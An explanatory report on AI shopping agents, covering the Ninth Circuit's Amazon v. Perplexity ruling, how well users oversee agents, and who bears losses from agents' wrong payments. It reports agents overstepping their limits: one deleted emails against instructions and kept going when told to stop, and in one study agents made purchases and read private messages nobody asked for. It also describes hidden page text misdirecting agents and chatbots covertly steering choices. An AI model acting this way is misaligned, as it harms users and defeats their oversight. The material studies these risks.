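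Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law in its April brief to the appeals court. At the hearing on 11 June, the judges were less sure. Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the case is that the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker said that nobody wrote the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

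### Who "accesses" a computer

The three judges sided with Perplexity on 4 August and lifted the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The district court had concentrated on whether Perplexity had permission, but the Ninth Circuit first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

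The court took its definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, which describes access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. McCarthy quotes their conclusion that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The one who accessed Amazon therefore had to be either Perplexity or the shopper, not the assistant.

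The judges treated the shopper as the one who entered Amazon's servers because only the shopper's computer exchanged data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots of pages and advised on the next step, which in the court's view did not amount to entry.

The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity like a friend who gives a customer directions over the phone while the customer is in a shop. Only the customer has entered the shop. The friend would also have entered if they had borrowed the customer's membership card and gone in themselves.

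That comparison fits the network traffic better than it fits the decisions. A customer on the phone hears each instruction and can refuse it, but Comet's user may give one instruction and look away while Perplexity's servers work out every step, including how many printers to put in the basket. Still, the legal question is who entered the computer, and the user's browser did that.

The court also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, customers who switched on the assistant might be criminals for helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise using a browser to shop. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they also worried that Amazon's reading would extend the law far beyond its purpose of preventing hacking.

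Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, although it was arguably stronger. The CDAFA covers a person who causes someone else's computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to that computer. Perplexity's instructions plausibly cause the user's browser to send input to Amazon. But the judges held that the state law also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was again the user.

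Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and the court found its evidence weak. Amazon argued that the assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience, but the court thought that customers who chose the assistant would blame the assistant. The court also found limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk. It decided that an injunction would harm the public because it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

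### Why an older Facebook case did not help Amazon

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, and continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a platform can revoke an outside company's permission even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and continued access after the letter breaks the CFAA. Amazon had likewise told an outside company to stay away, and that company had continued with its users' consent.

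The judges gave two reasons for treating Perplexity differently from Power Ventures. First, the court in *Power Ventures* had mostly analyzed permission and had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook. Second, Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Power Ventures' own systems sent those messages, while Comet's traffic ran through the user's computer.

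Perplexity's product looked more like UpVoice, the browser extension in the 2022 district court case *Meta v. BrandTotal*. UpVoice collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the district court held that it did not access Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that Comet's assistant did more than collect data passively. But neither Perplexity's nor BrandTotal's own servers contacted the platform, which Ropes & Gray regard as the fact that decided the case.

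| Software | What it does | Whose computers contact the platform | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Causes messages to go out on Facebook | Power Ventures' own | Liable for continuing after Facebook's letter |
| UpVoice | Collects data that Meta has sent to the user | The user's | No access by its maker |
| Comet's assistant | Navigates Amazon and buys goods | The user's | Probably no access by Perplexity |
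| Muse | Shops for the user from Meta's cloud | Meta's | No ruling yet |

### How far the decision reaches

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case then continued in the district court, because the appeal had settled only whether Amazon should get an injunction before trial. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow the ruling, although it is the first by any federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

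The judges kept their ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including tort (the law of civil wrongs). In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court considered only two statutes and one design of agent, so Rijo (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

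An agent that runs on its developer's servers might well lose the same case. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Meta's computers would therefore contact Amazon directly. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and Meta refused, so the facts are closer to *Power Ventures* than Comet's were.

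Meta still has a reasonable argument. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a copyright case about Cablevision, which let customers record television on the company's own machines. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. A judge could similarly decide that a shopper who sends Muse to Amazon is using a rented computer, and so is the one who accesses Amazon's site.

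Goldman also cites a case that supports the opposite conclusion. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. A developer that actively helps its agent evade a platform's defences may therefore become responsible for the visit, though nobody knows exactly what help would be enough.

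Amazon now relies on contract law in an amended complaint it filed against Perplexity on 21 September, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The judges had limited their decision to the evidence before them, so proof that the technology works differently could reopen the question of access.

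Contract law has helped a platform in this position before. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the collection of public LinkedIn profiles as unauthorised access under the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake ones. According to Ropes & Gray, both sides consented in December 2022 to end the case with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon will similarly have to show that a contract binds Perplexity, which is harder if only shoppers accepted the terms.

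### What a platform can still do

A platform can shut out an agent without going to court, as Amazon did with Muse. On Sunday, 20 September, Amazon began showing a pop-up to people who had sent Muse to shop there, warning that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The block worked within hours, whereas the case against Perplexity had already taken ten months.

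Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, but recognised the assistant anyway, probably because its traffic came from Meta's servers. Comet's traffic comes from customers' own computers, so to block it reliably, Amazon might have to inspect how people type and click, or make everyone solve more puzzles. Some real customers would fail these checks and abandon their purchases.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling could make this problem worse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes from it that agent developers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage agents that work through users' browsers and devices. A developer that takes this advice gets more legal protection by choosing the design that platforms find hardest to detect. This design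 does help oversight in one way, because the user can watch the browser and close it.

A platform can also act against the customer by suspending the account or claiming damages for breach of contract. But a retailer does not want to lose a paying customer, and its loss from one unwelcome agent's order may be too small to justify a damages claim. Amazon could also threaten the user with a claim under the CFAA, since the court identified the user as the one who accesses its computers. That claim looks weak while the customer has a valid account, because *Van Buren* held that the CFAA does not make it a crime to use permitted access for an improper purpose.

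Before August, a cease-and-desist letter seemed to give platforms a strong legal threat against a company like Perplexity. *Power Ventures* suggested that every visit after the letter could break a federal criminal law. In the western states, the letter no longer creates that risk for a company whose agent works through the user's browser. If a model provider bans circumventing platforms' terms, Amazon can still ask it to enforce that ban.

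A complete block is also a crude way to oversee agents. It would have prevented the $1,000 printer order, but it would also stop a careful agent from buying one printer for $250. It also discourages the honest labels that would let the marketplace check agents' orders more closely. A platform that admitted named agents, capped their orders from new sellers and banned those that caused repeated complaints would prevent much of the same harm while restricting shoppers less.

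### Protection for customers or protection from rivals?

Platforms have good reasons to want control over agents. An agent with a customer's login can reach an address, an order history and a stored card, and text on a seller's page may be able to misdirect it. If that happens, the platform has to deal with the refund and an angry customer. Amazon told reporters that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage without seeing them. Both statements could be true, because Meta's servers may store passwords that the model never sees.

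Detecting fraud is another good reason for a platform to know which visitors are agents. A marketplace can compare thousands of orders and notice that a new seller's printers sell only to agents, but only if it knows which buyers are agents. Advertising also depends on this information. A seller who pays to show a printer to shoppers gets little from an advertisement that only software loads, and may pay for clicks from agents that the advertisement could not influence.

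Other website owners have similar worries. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon, and trade associations for retailers and airlines also filed briefs in the case. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A small shop has an even stronger claim to refuse agents if their requests severely slow its website.

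Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to protect its own sales, and accuses it of caring more about advertisements, sponsored results and upselling than about helping customers to buy efficiently. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable printer ignores the sponsored ones, and if many shoppers used such agents, sellers would pay Amazon less to appear first. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at $68 billion, around a tenth of its total revenue.

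Some of Amazon's objections support this suspicion. It complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products that do not reflect their history, but customers may reasonably want to avoid this personalisation. If every agent must respect a shop's decision not to take part, so must Amazon's own agent when it shops on other companies' websites.

EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Perplexity in separate briefs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says that the second brief, which the institute joined, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. Under that reading, a website could turn its preferences about software into criminal law. A shopper who disliked sponsored results might then need Amazon's permission to use a tool that skips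 them.

The risk is greatest when the platform is dominant. Customers of a small printer shop that bans agents can go to another shop. But if Amazon, the world's largest online marketplace, bans every agent except its own, people who want an agent to shop there have to use Amazon's, and a rival agent may never gain enough users to compete. Amazon's agent would also work for the company that sells advertising on the site.

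The evidence so far does not justify a blanket ban on security grounds. Amazon had every reason to show the courts its best evidence of harm from Comet, and the Ninth Circuit found that evidence weak. However, the record was early and covered only one product, and Muse handles logins differently. Amazon's strongest demand is that agents identify themselves, because a marketplace needs that identification to investigate fraud, whatever it thinks of its competitors. Its claim to an unlimited right to exclude agents that comply is much harder to defend, and such a right gives developers a reason to keep hiding their agents.

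## How well can users supervise the agents they answer for?

Model providers' terms make users responsible for what their agents do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that people often approve harmful actions and miss mistakes, even when they feel confident. Users seem to do better when they set limits in advance or check a few important decisions, such as the total at checkout.

### The controls and their defaults

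Users can set many agents to ask for approval before taking consequential actions, or restrict them to certain websites and tools. An agent with read-only access to a bank account can't move money, though it can still learn things the user would rather keep private. Many products also have a stop button and show a log of the agent's actions. Workplace products also let an administrator control every employee's agent.

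Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research agent for web browsing, gives users a fairly complete set of controls. They can edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point, approve irreversible steps and read a summary at the end (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

Commercial products differ in what they turn on by default. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and Team plans have started in *auto mode* unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).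 In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps.

OpenAI's products still prompt users for approval at certain points, such as before making a payment in ChatGPT or visiting a new website in Codex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Codex and Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent, also let users approve an action once or for a whole session or longer.

These defaults matter most when the user is away. An agent that needs approval for each step must wait for the user to return. In auto mode, Claude Code keeps working, and if the check blocks an action, it tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, an unattended purchase should stop at the confirmation step.

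A typed instruction is much weaker than any of these controls. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that the agent deleted emails anyway, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that it did not stop when she told it to.

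### How people use approval prompts

Users approve more of an agent's actions automatically as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including those in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

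When Claude Code asks for permission, users approve 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they think harder about plans than about individual commands.

Anthropic also tested whether people read the prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a very poor result for human review, even with two caveats. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify a new default in its own product.

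*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. Some also reported that agents did more than they were asked to, while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use. A permission prompt doesn't catch this, because the agent already has permission to work in those folders.

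### Do people notice mistakes in time?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent made a mistake that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden mistakes that had usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

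A visible mistake made participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came in the task right after a visible one, compared with only 1 of 11 when a task without mistakes came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that even one success can make people relax again.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise Magentic-UI on three web tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it even though the browser showed only two. The researchers later built a clearer display and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more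 accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence from a study of 22 participants and 16 test websites, each with one manipulative feature such as a box ticked in advance. Participants used half of the sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent using the other half. They avoided the trick more often when supervising on ten sites, equally often on four where everybody already avoided it, and less often on two. On the site with a harmful default setting, 33% of people working alone avoided it, compared with 80% of supervisors, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

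Supervisors nevertheless noticed fewer of the tricks, because they concentrated on what the agent had selected. Operator was also the best of the six agents tested at avoiding tricks by itself, so some of the improvement probably came from the agent. The participants had no other work while they watched, unlike someone who sends an agent shopping to save time.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent on everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model that handled some actions and passed the rest to them, and a third set rules in advance.

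| Method | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% |
| Model handles some, user decides the rest | 54% |
| User sets standing rules | 40% |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

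No real money was at stake in Yan's simulation, and some of the unrequested actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, which weakens the comparison slightly. But participants approved many actions that were harder to excuse, including 17 of 23 requests to read private messages in the standing-rules group.

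### Why more prompts can give less protection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines *approval fatigue* as the tendency to stop paying close attention to approvals after giving many of them. Testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose a developer receives 200 prompts a day, one of which is harmful and equally likely to come at any point. If the developer has a 17% chance of noticing it when it is among the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance when it comes later, the overall chance of catching it is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200, or 8%. The harmful action would go through on about 23 of every 25 working days.

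| Prompts per day, one of them harmful | Chance of catching the harmful one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 200 | 8% |
| 400 | 6.5% |

These percentages are rough. The testers who got past 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers, and people may take more care with their own files. But careful reading, at 30 seconds a prompt, would take the developer 100 minutes a day, and the right response would be the same for 199 of the 200 prompts.

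Cutting the number of prompts helps, but 17% is still a poor rate. An automated check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands would stop the harmful one on about 22 of the 25 days. This works only if the check blocks the action itself, because if it asks the user, the result depends on the user again. The model in Yan's experiment passed all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them.

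Automated checks make mistakes too. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with examples designed to fool it, the check missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What an attentive user cannot see

A user who reads every prompt can still lack the information to judge it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) explains that an agent handles the user's instruction together with text from web pages, and cannot reliably treat only the user's instruction as a command. The agent may also read parts of a page's code that the browser never displays, so a user watching the same page might not see the instruction that misleads the agent.

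In the printer case, the user could catch the order for four printers at checkout. But suppose the hidden text only leads the agent to choose the fraudulent seller, and the agent orders one printer for $250. The confirmation then matches the user's request exactly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human review is not a real control if the reviewer is given the wrong evidence or is brought in after the agent has acted.

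A conflict of interest inside the agent is even harder to detect. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. A user shopping for a printer may never learn that the agent left out a cheaper one.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much a biased assistant can change people's choices. Its 2,012 participants each chose an ebook from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Fewer than one in four people in that chatbot group noticed any bias.

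The effect depended on the chatbot persuading people. When it listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, not significantly more than with search. Clear labels and an advance warning did little to help, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but even fewer noticed.

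When an agent buys for its user, the user doesn't make the final choice, so the agent can be biased without having to persuade anyone. The marketplace can also sway the agent. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes research by Allouah and colleagues which found that shopping agents tend to penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour ones that carry the platform's endorsement. Disclosure doesn't solve this problem for a user who never sees the options the agent rejected.

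### What a firm can do that a consumer cannot

A firm can separate the person who uses the agent from the person who sets its limits. With Claude Code, an administrator can set the default mode for the whole organisation, turn off auto mode, or list actions that the automated check must never approve, even if an employee asks. The administrator makes such a decision once, without the pressure of a half-finished task. Garner Health, a US company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees.

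Anthropic also gave firms more time than individual users to prepare for its new default, auto mode. It left auto mode off for Enterprise customers at first and promised to notify their administrators before turning it on. Individual users got a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode unless they had already chosen another setting.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, authority to act and procedures to follow. A firm can have a security team provide these, while a consumer has to provide them alone. A firm can also rotate reviewers and train staff to recognise fatigue, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends.

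But firms have their own weaknesses. Their employees skip reviews, partly because of deadlines. Vorwerck (2026) points out in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A firm may also need logs that another company holds.

### Do experienced users supervise differently?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, but by watching and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step. This would explain why these users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. On this view, requiring approval for every action would slow people down without making them safer.

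Some independent evidence supports this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Counting approvals would miss most of this work.

But a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions those users stopped or missed.

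Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents made no difference to how many hidden mistakes people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Someone who has sent an agent shopping 500 times may therefore be no better than a first-time user at spotting a fraudulent printer seller. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rely on automation for a long time can lose the skills they need to supervise it.

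The argument also fits programming better than shopping. A developer can test code and undo a change before releasing it, so they often have time to step in after the agent has made a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise. But an agent can complete a purchase within minutes, and a user who isn't watching has no chance to interrupt.

### The user's share of the work

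Users should have a large part in *capping* agents, because only they know what they want and how much they can afford to lose. Yan's results are a reason not to rely on broad rules, but participants could choose only "allow", "ask" or "never" for all spending, and could not set an amount. Users might find it easier to commit to a $300 limit on total spending, although Yan did not test this. Developers should still provide safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

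Users can do only a small part of the monitoring. They can check whether a result matches their request and look over their accounts afterwards. It isn't reasonable to expect them to read hundreds of commands, find hidden instructions or detect a bias that the agent's developer has not disclosed. Developers and providers are much better placed to do this.

Every user should be able to halt an agent immediately, but no one should count on users to do it in time, especially when the agent works while they sleep.

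Approval prompts are still worthwhile for a few important decisions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants almost always examined the agent's actions when it asked them to confirm, for example before placing an order. The prompt should make any mismatch between the user's instruction and the agent's action obvious. The developer's software has both the instruction and the basket, so it could warn the user: "You asked for one printer for up to $300. This order is for four, at $1,000."

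## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment?

A US consumer who gives an agent a debit card will usually have to pay for whatever the agent buys with it, including things they never wanted. If a thief had placed the same order with a stolen card, a consumer who reported the theft promptly would lose at most $50. New payment schemes can block many wrong purchases before any money moves by using software outside the AI model to enforce a limit. But they mostly don't specify who pays if a wrong purchase gets through.

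### How the new payment schemes work

An agent with an ordinary stored card can spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepts it. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI launched with the payment processor Stripe in 2025, gives the merchant a narrower credential. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment processor issues a token that works once, up to a maximum amount, and then expires. The sample on the protocol's *Delegate payment* page also ties the token to one merchant and one checkout session. The protocol's current stable version dates from 17 April 2026, according to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

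The token enforces the user's $300 budget only if the agent developer's software takes the token's maximum from the user's instruction. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the token as limited to the basket total. That limit stops a merchant from charging more than the basket total, but if the agent has put four $250 printers in the basket, the limit is $1,000 and the token pays for all four.

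Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record, called a *mandate*, of what the user authorised. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Users who are present sign the finished basket. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, such as one printer for at most $300, and the agent later signs the order with its own cryptographic key.

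The merchant must then check the order against the limits in the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the payment credential must check the payment mandate. Both checks must run in predictable code rather than in a language model, so that hidden text on a seller's page can't change the result.

However, the agent drafts the mandate. The user signs it on a screen that no language model controls, but still has to read it. If the agent writes "$300 per printer" and the user signs without noticing, an order for four printers passes every check, and the signed mandate becomes evidence against the user.

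FBT Gibbons found that, as of April 2026, Visa's public rules required agent transactions to follow Visa's identity checks and use a special payment token. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April. Visa also lets a user set a limit, such as $100 for a pair of shoes, and its network checks each purchase against that limit.

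Mastercard has an Agent Pay programme and its own "agentic tokens", but in April FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Mastercard and Santander had already completed a live agent payment in Europe in March, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

Older card rules fit agents badly. They distinguish payments that a cardholder makes on the spot from payments that a merchant takes later with earlier permission. If an agent waits three weeks for a price to drop and then picks a shop itself, its payment fits neither category. Banks also often send a one-time code to the cardholder's phone, which an agent working alone on a server can't receive. If a bank drops the code so that legitimate agents can pay, it removes a step that might have shown the user the total.

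Users can also withdraw permission at any time by revoking the OpenAI and Stripe protocol's tokens, according to FirstPier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)*, a marketing glossary. AP2 recommends that advance mandates expire as soon as the agent has had time to finish its task.

### When does a mistaken purchase count as unauthorised?

*Regulation E*, which implements a 1978 federal law, covers electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Its regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains the main test in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

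Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, how much of an unauthorised transfer a consumer has to pay depends on how soon they report it. Suppose a thief steals a debit card and spends $1,000. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. If they wait longer and the thief spends the money after those two days, they can lose up to $500, provided the bank shows that prompt notice would have prevented it. A consumer who leaves an unauthorised charge on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose the full amount of later transfers that a report would have stopped.

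These limits probably don't protect a user whose own agent exceeds its authority. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a card to a person "such as a family member or co-worker" is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The developer may never tell the bank that a user pressed stop in the agent's app, so a user who suspects that the agent will keep buying should tell the bank as well.

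Software may not count as a "person", but the user seems to bear the loss either way. If a court treated the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's assistant, the user would have made the payment, and under Regulation E a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else started it. If the court treated the agent's developer as the person using the card, the comment on exceeded authority would apply.

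A user has a better argument if a fraudster planted instructions for the agent. A transfer is unauthorised when the person who starts it obtained the card or login through fraud, and the CFPB applies this to stolen login details and hacked computers. If hidden text makes the agent send the card number to a seller, who then charges it, the user should have the normal protection. The user's protection is less clear if the text makes the agent place the order itself, because the fraudster never obtained the card.

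Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. A bank could reply that it transferred exactly the $1,000 the merchant requested, so the mistake was in the order, not the transfer.

Two other protections apply regardless of the agent's terms. A bank can't use a consumer's carelessness to increase their liability for an unauthorised transfer, and no contract can waive the consumer's rights under the 1978 law. OpenAI's clause on purchases therefore can't remove a right to a refund, but these protections don't create one when the payment counts as authorised. Businesses get less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

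### Why a credit card is safer

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* contains almost the same rule on exceeded authority, so paying by credit card does not make an agent's mistaken purchase unauthorised. The consumer owes at most $50 for unauthorised purchases, and nothing if someone placed the order online with only the card number.

The fraud rule is also broader because it covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, even if they didn't obtain the card from the consumer. This could describe a seller whose hidden text made the agent order four printers, but the argument is new and users shouldn't count on it.

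The bigger advantage is that cardholders can dispute a purchase they did authorise. They can report a billing error if the goods never arrive. They can also raise most claims against the merchant with the card issuer, but only after trying to settle with the merchant and only up to the amount still unpaid. For these claims, the purchase must normally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

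The buyer therefore has a good chance of getting the $1,000 back, because the fraudulent seller never shipped the printers. But if an honest seller had delivered four working printers, the buyer would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy, and could end up worse off than after the fraud.

Card networks add their own protections to both debit and credit cards. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the main networks have voluntarily removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised transactions and offer extra rights to a *chargeback*, a reversal of the payment through the bank. The liability protection again applies only if the payment counts as unauthorised, but a cardholder can seek a chargeback for undelivered goods even if the payment was authorised. This right matters most to debit card users, because Regulation E doesn't list undelivered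 goods among the errors a bank must correct.

### The European rules

In the EU, the second payment services directive (PSD2) of 2015 also makes refunds depend on authorisation. The payer must consent in the form agreed with their bank, and for many online payments they must also prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the payer was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving an agent a card and its security codes was grossly negligent, an argument that Regulation E would not allow.

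PSD2 may also help the user through Article 76, which lets a consumer reclaim an authorised card payment if they didn't approve the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask. Someone who approved "up to €300" and was charged €1,000 seems to qualify. But if the agent's click at checkout counts as the user's own approval of €1,000, the user has approved the exact amount and loses this right.

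EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of these rules. PSD2's rules continue to apply until the new ones take effect.

### The $1,000 printer order, paid for in three ways

If the agent pays by debit card and there is no mandate, the bank has no $300 limit to compare with the charge, so the payment goes through. Regulation E most likely leaves the user with the whole $1,000 loss. The user can still ask for a chargeback because the printers never arrived. If that succeeds, the marketplace that took the payment has to return it and try to recover the money from a seller who has probably disappeared.

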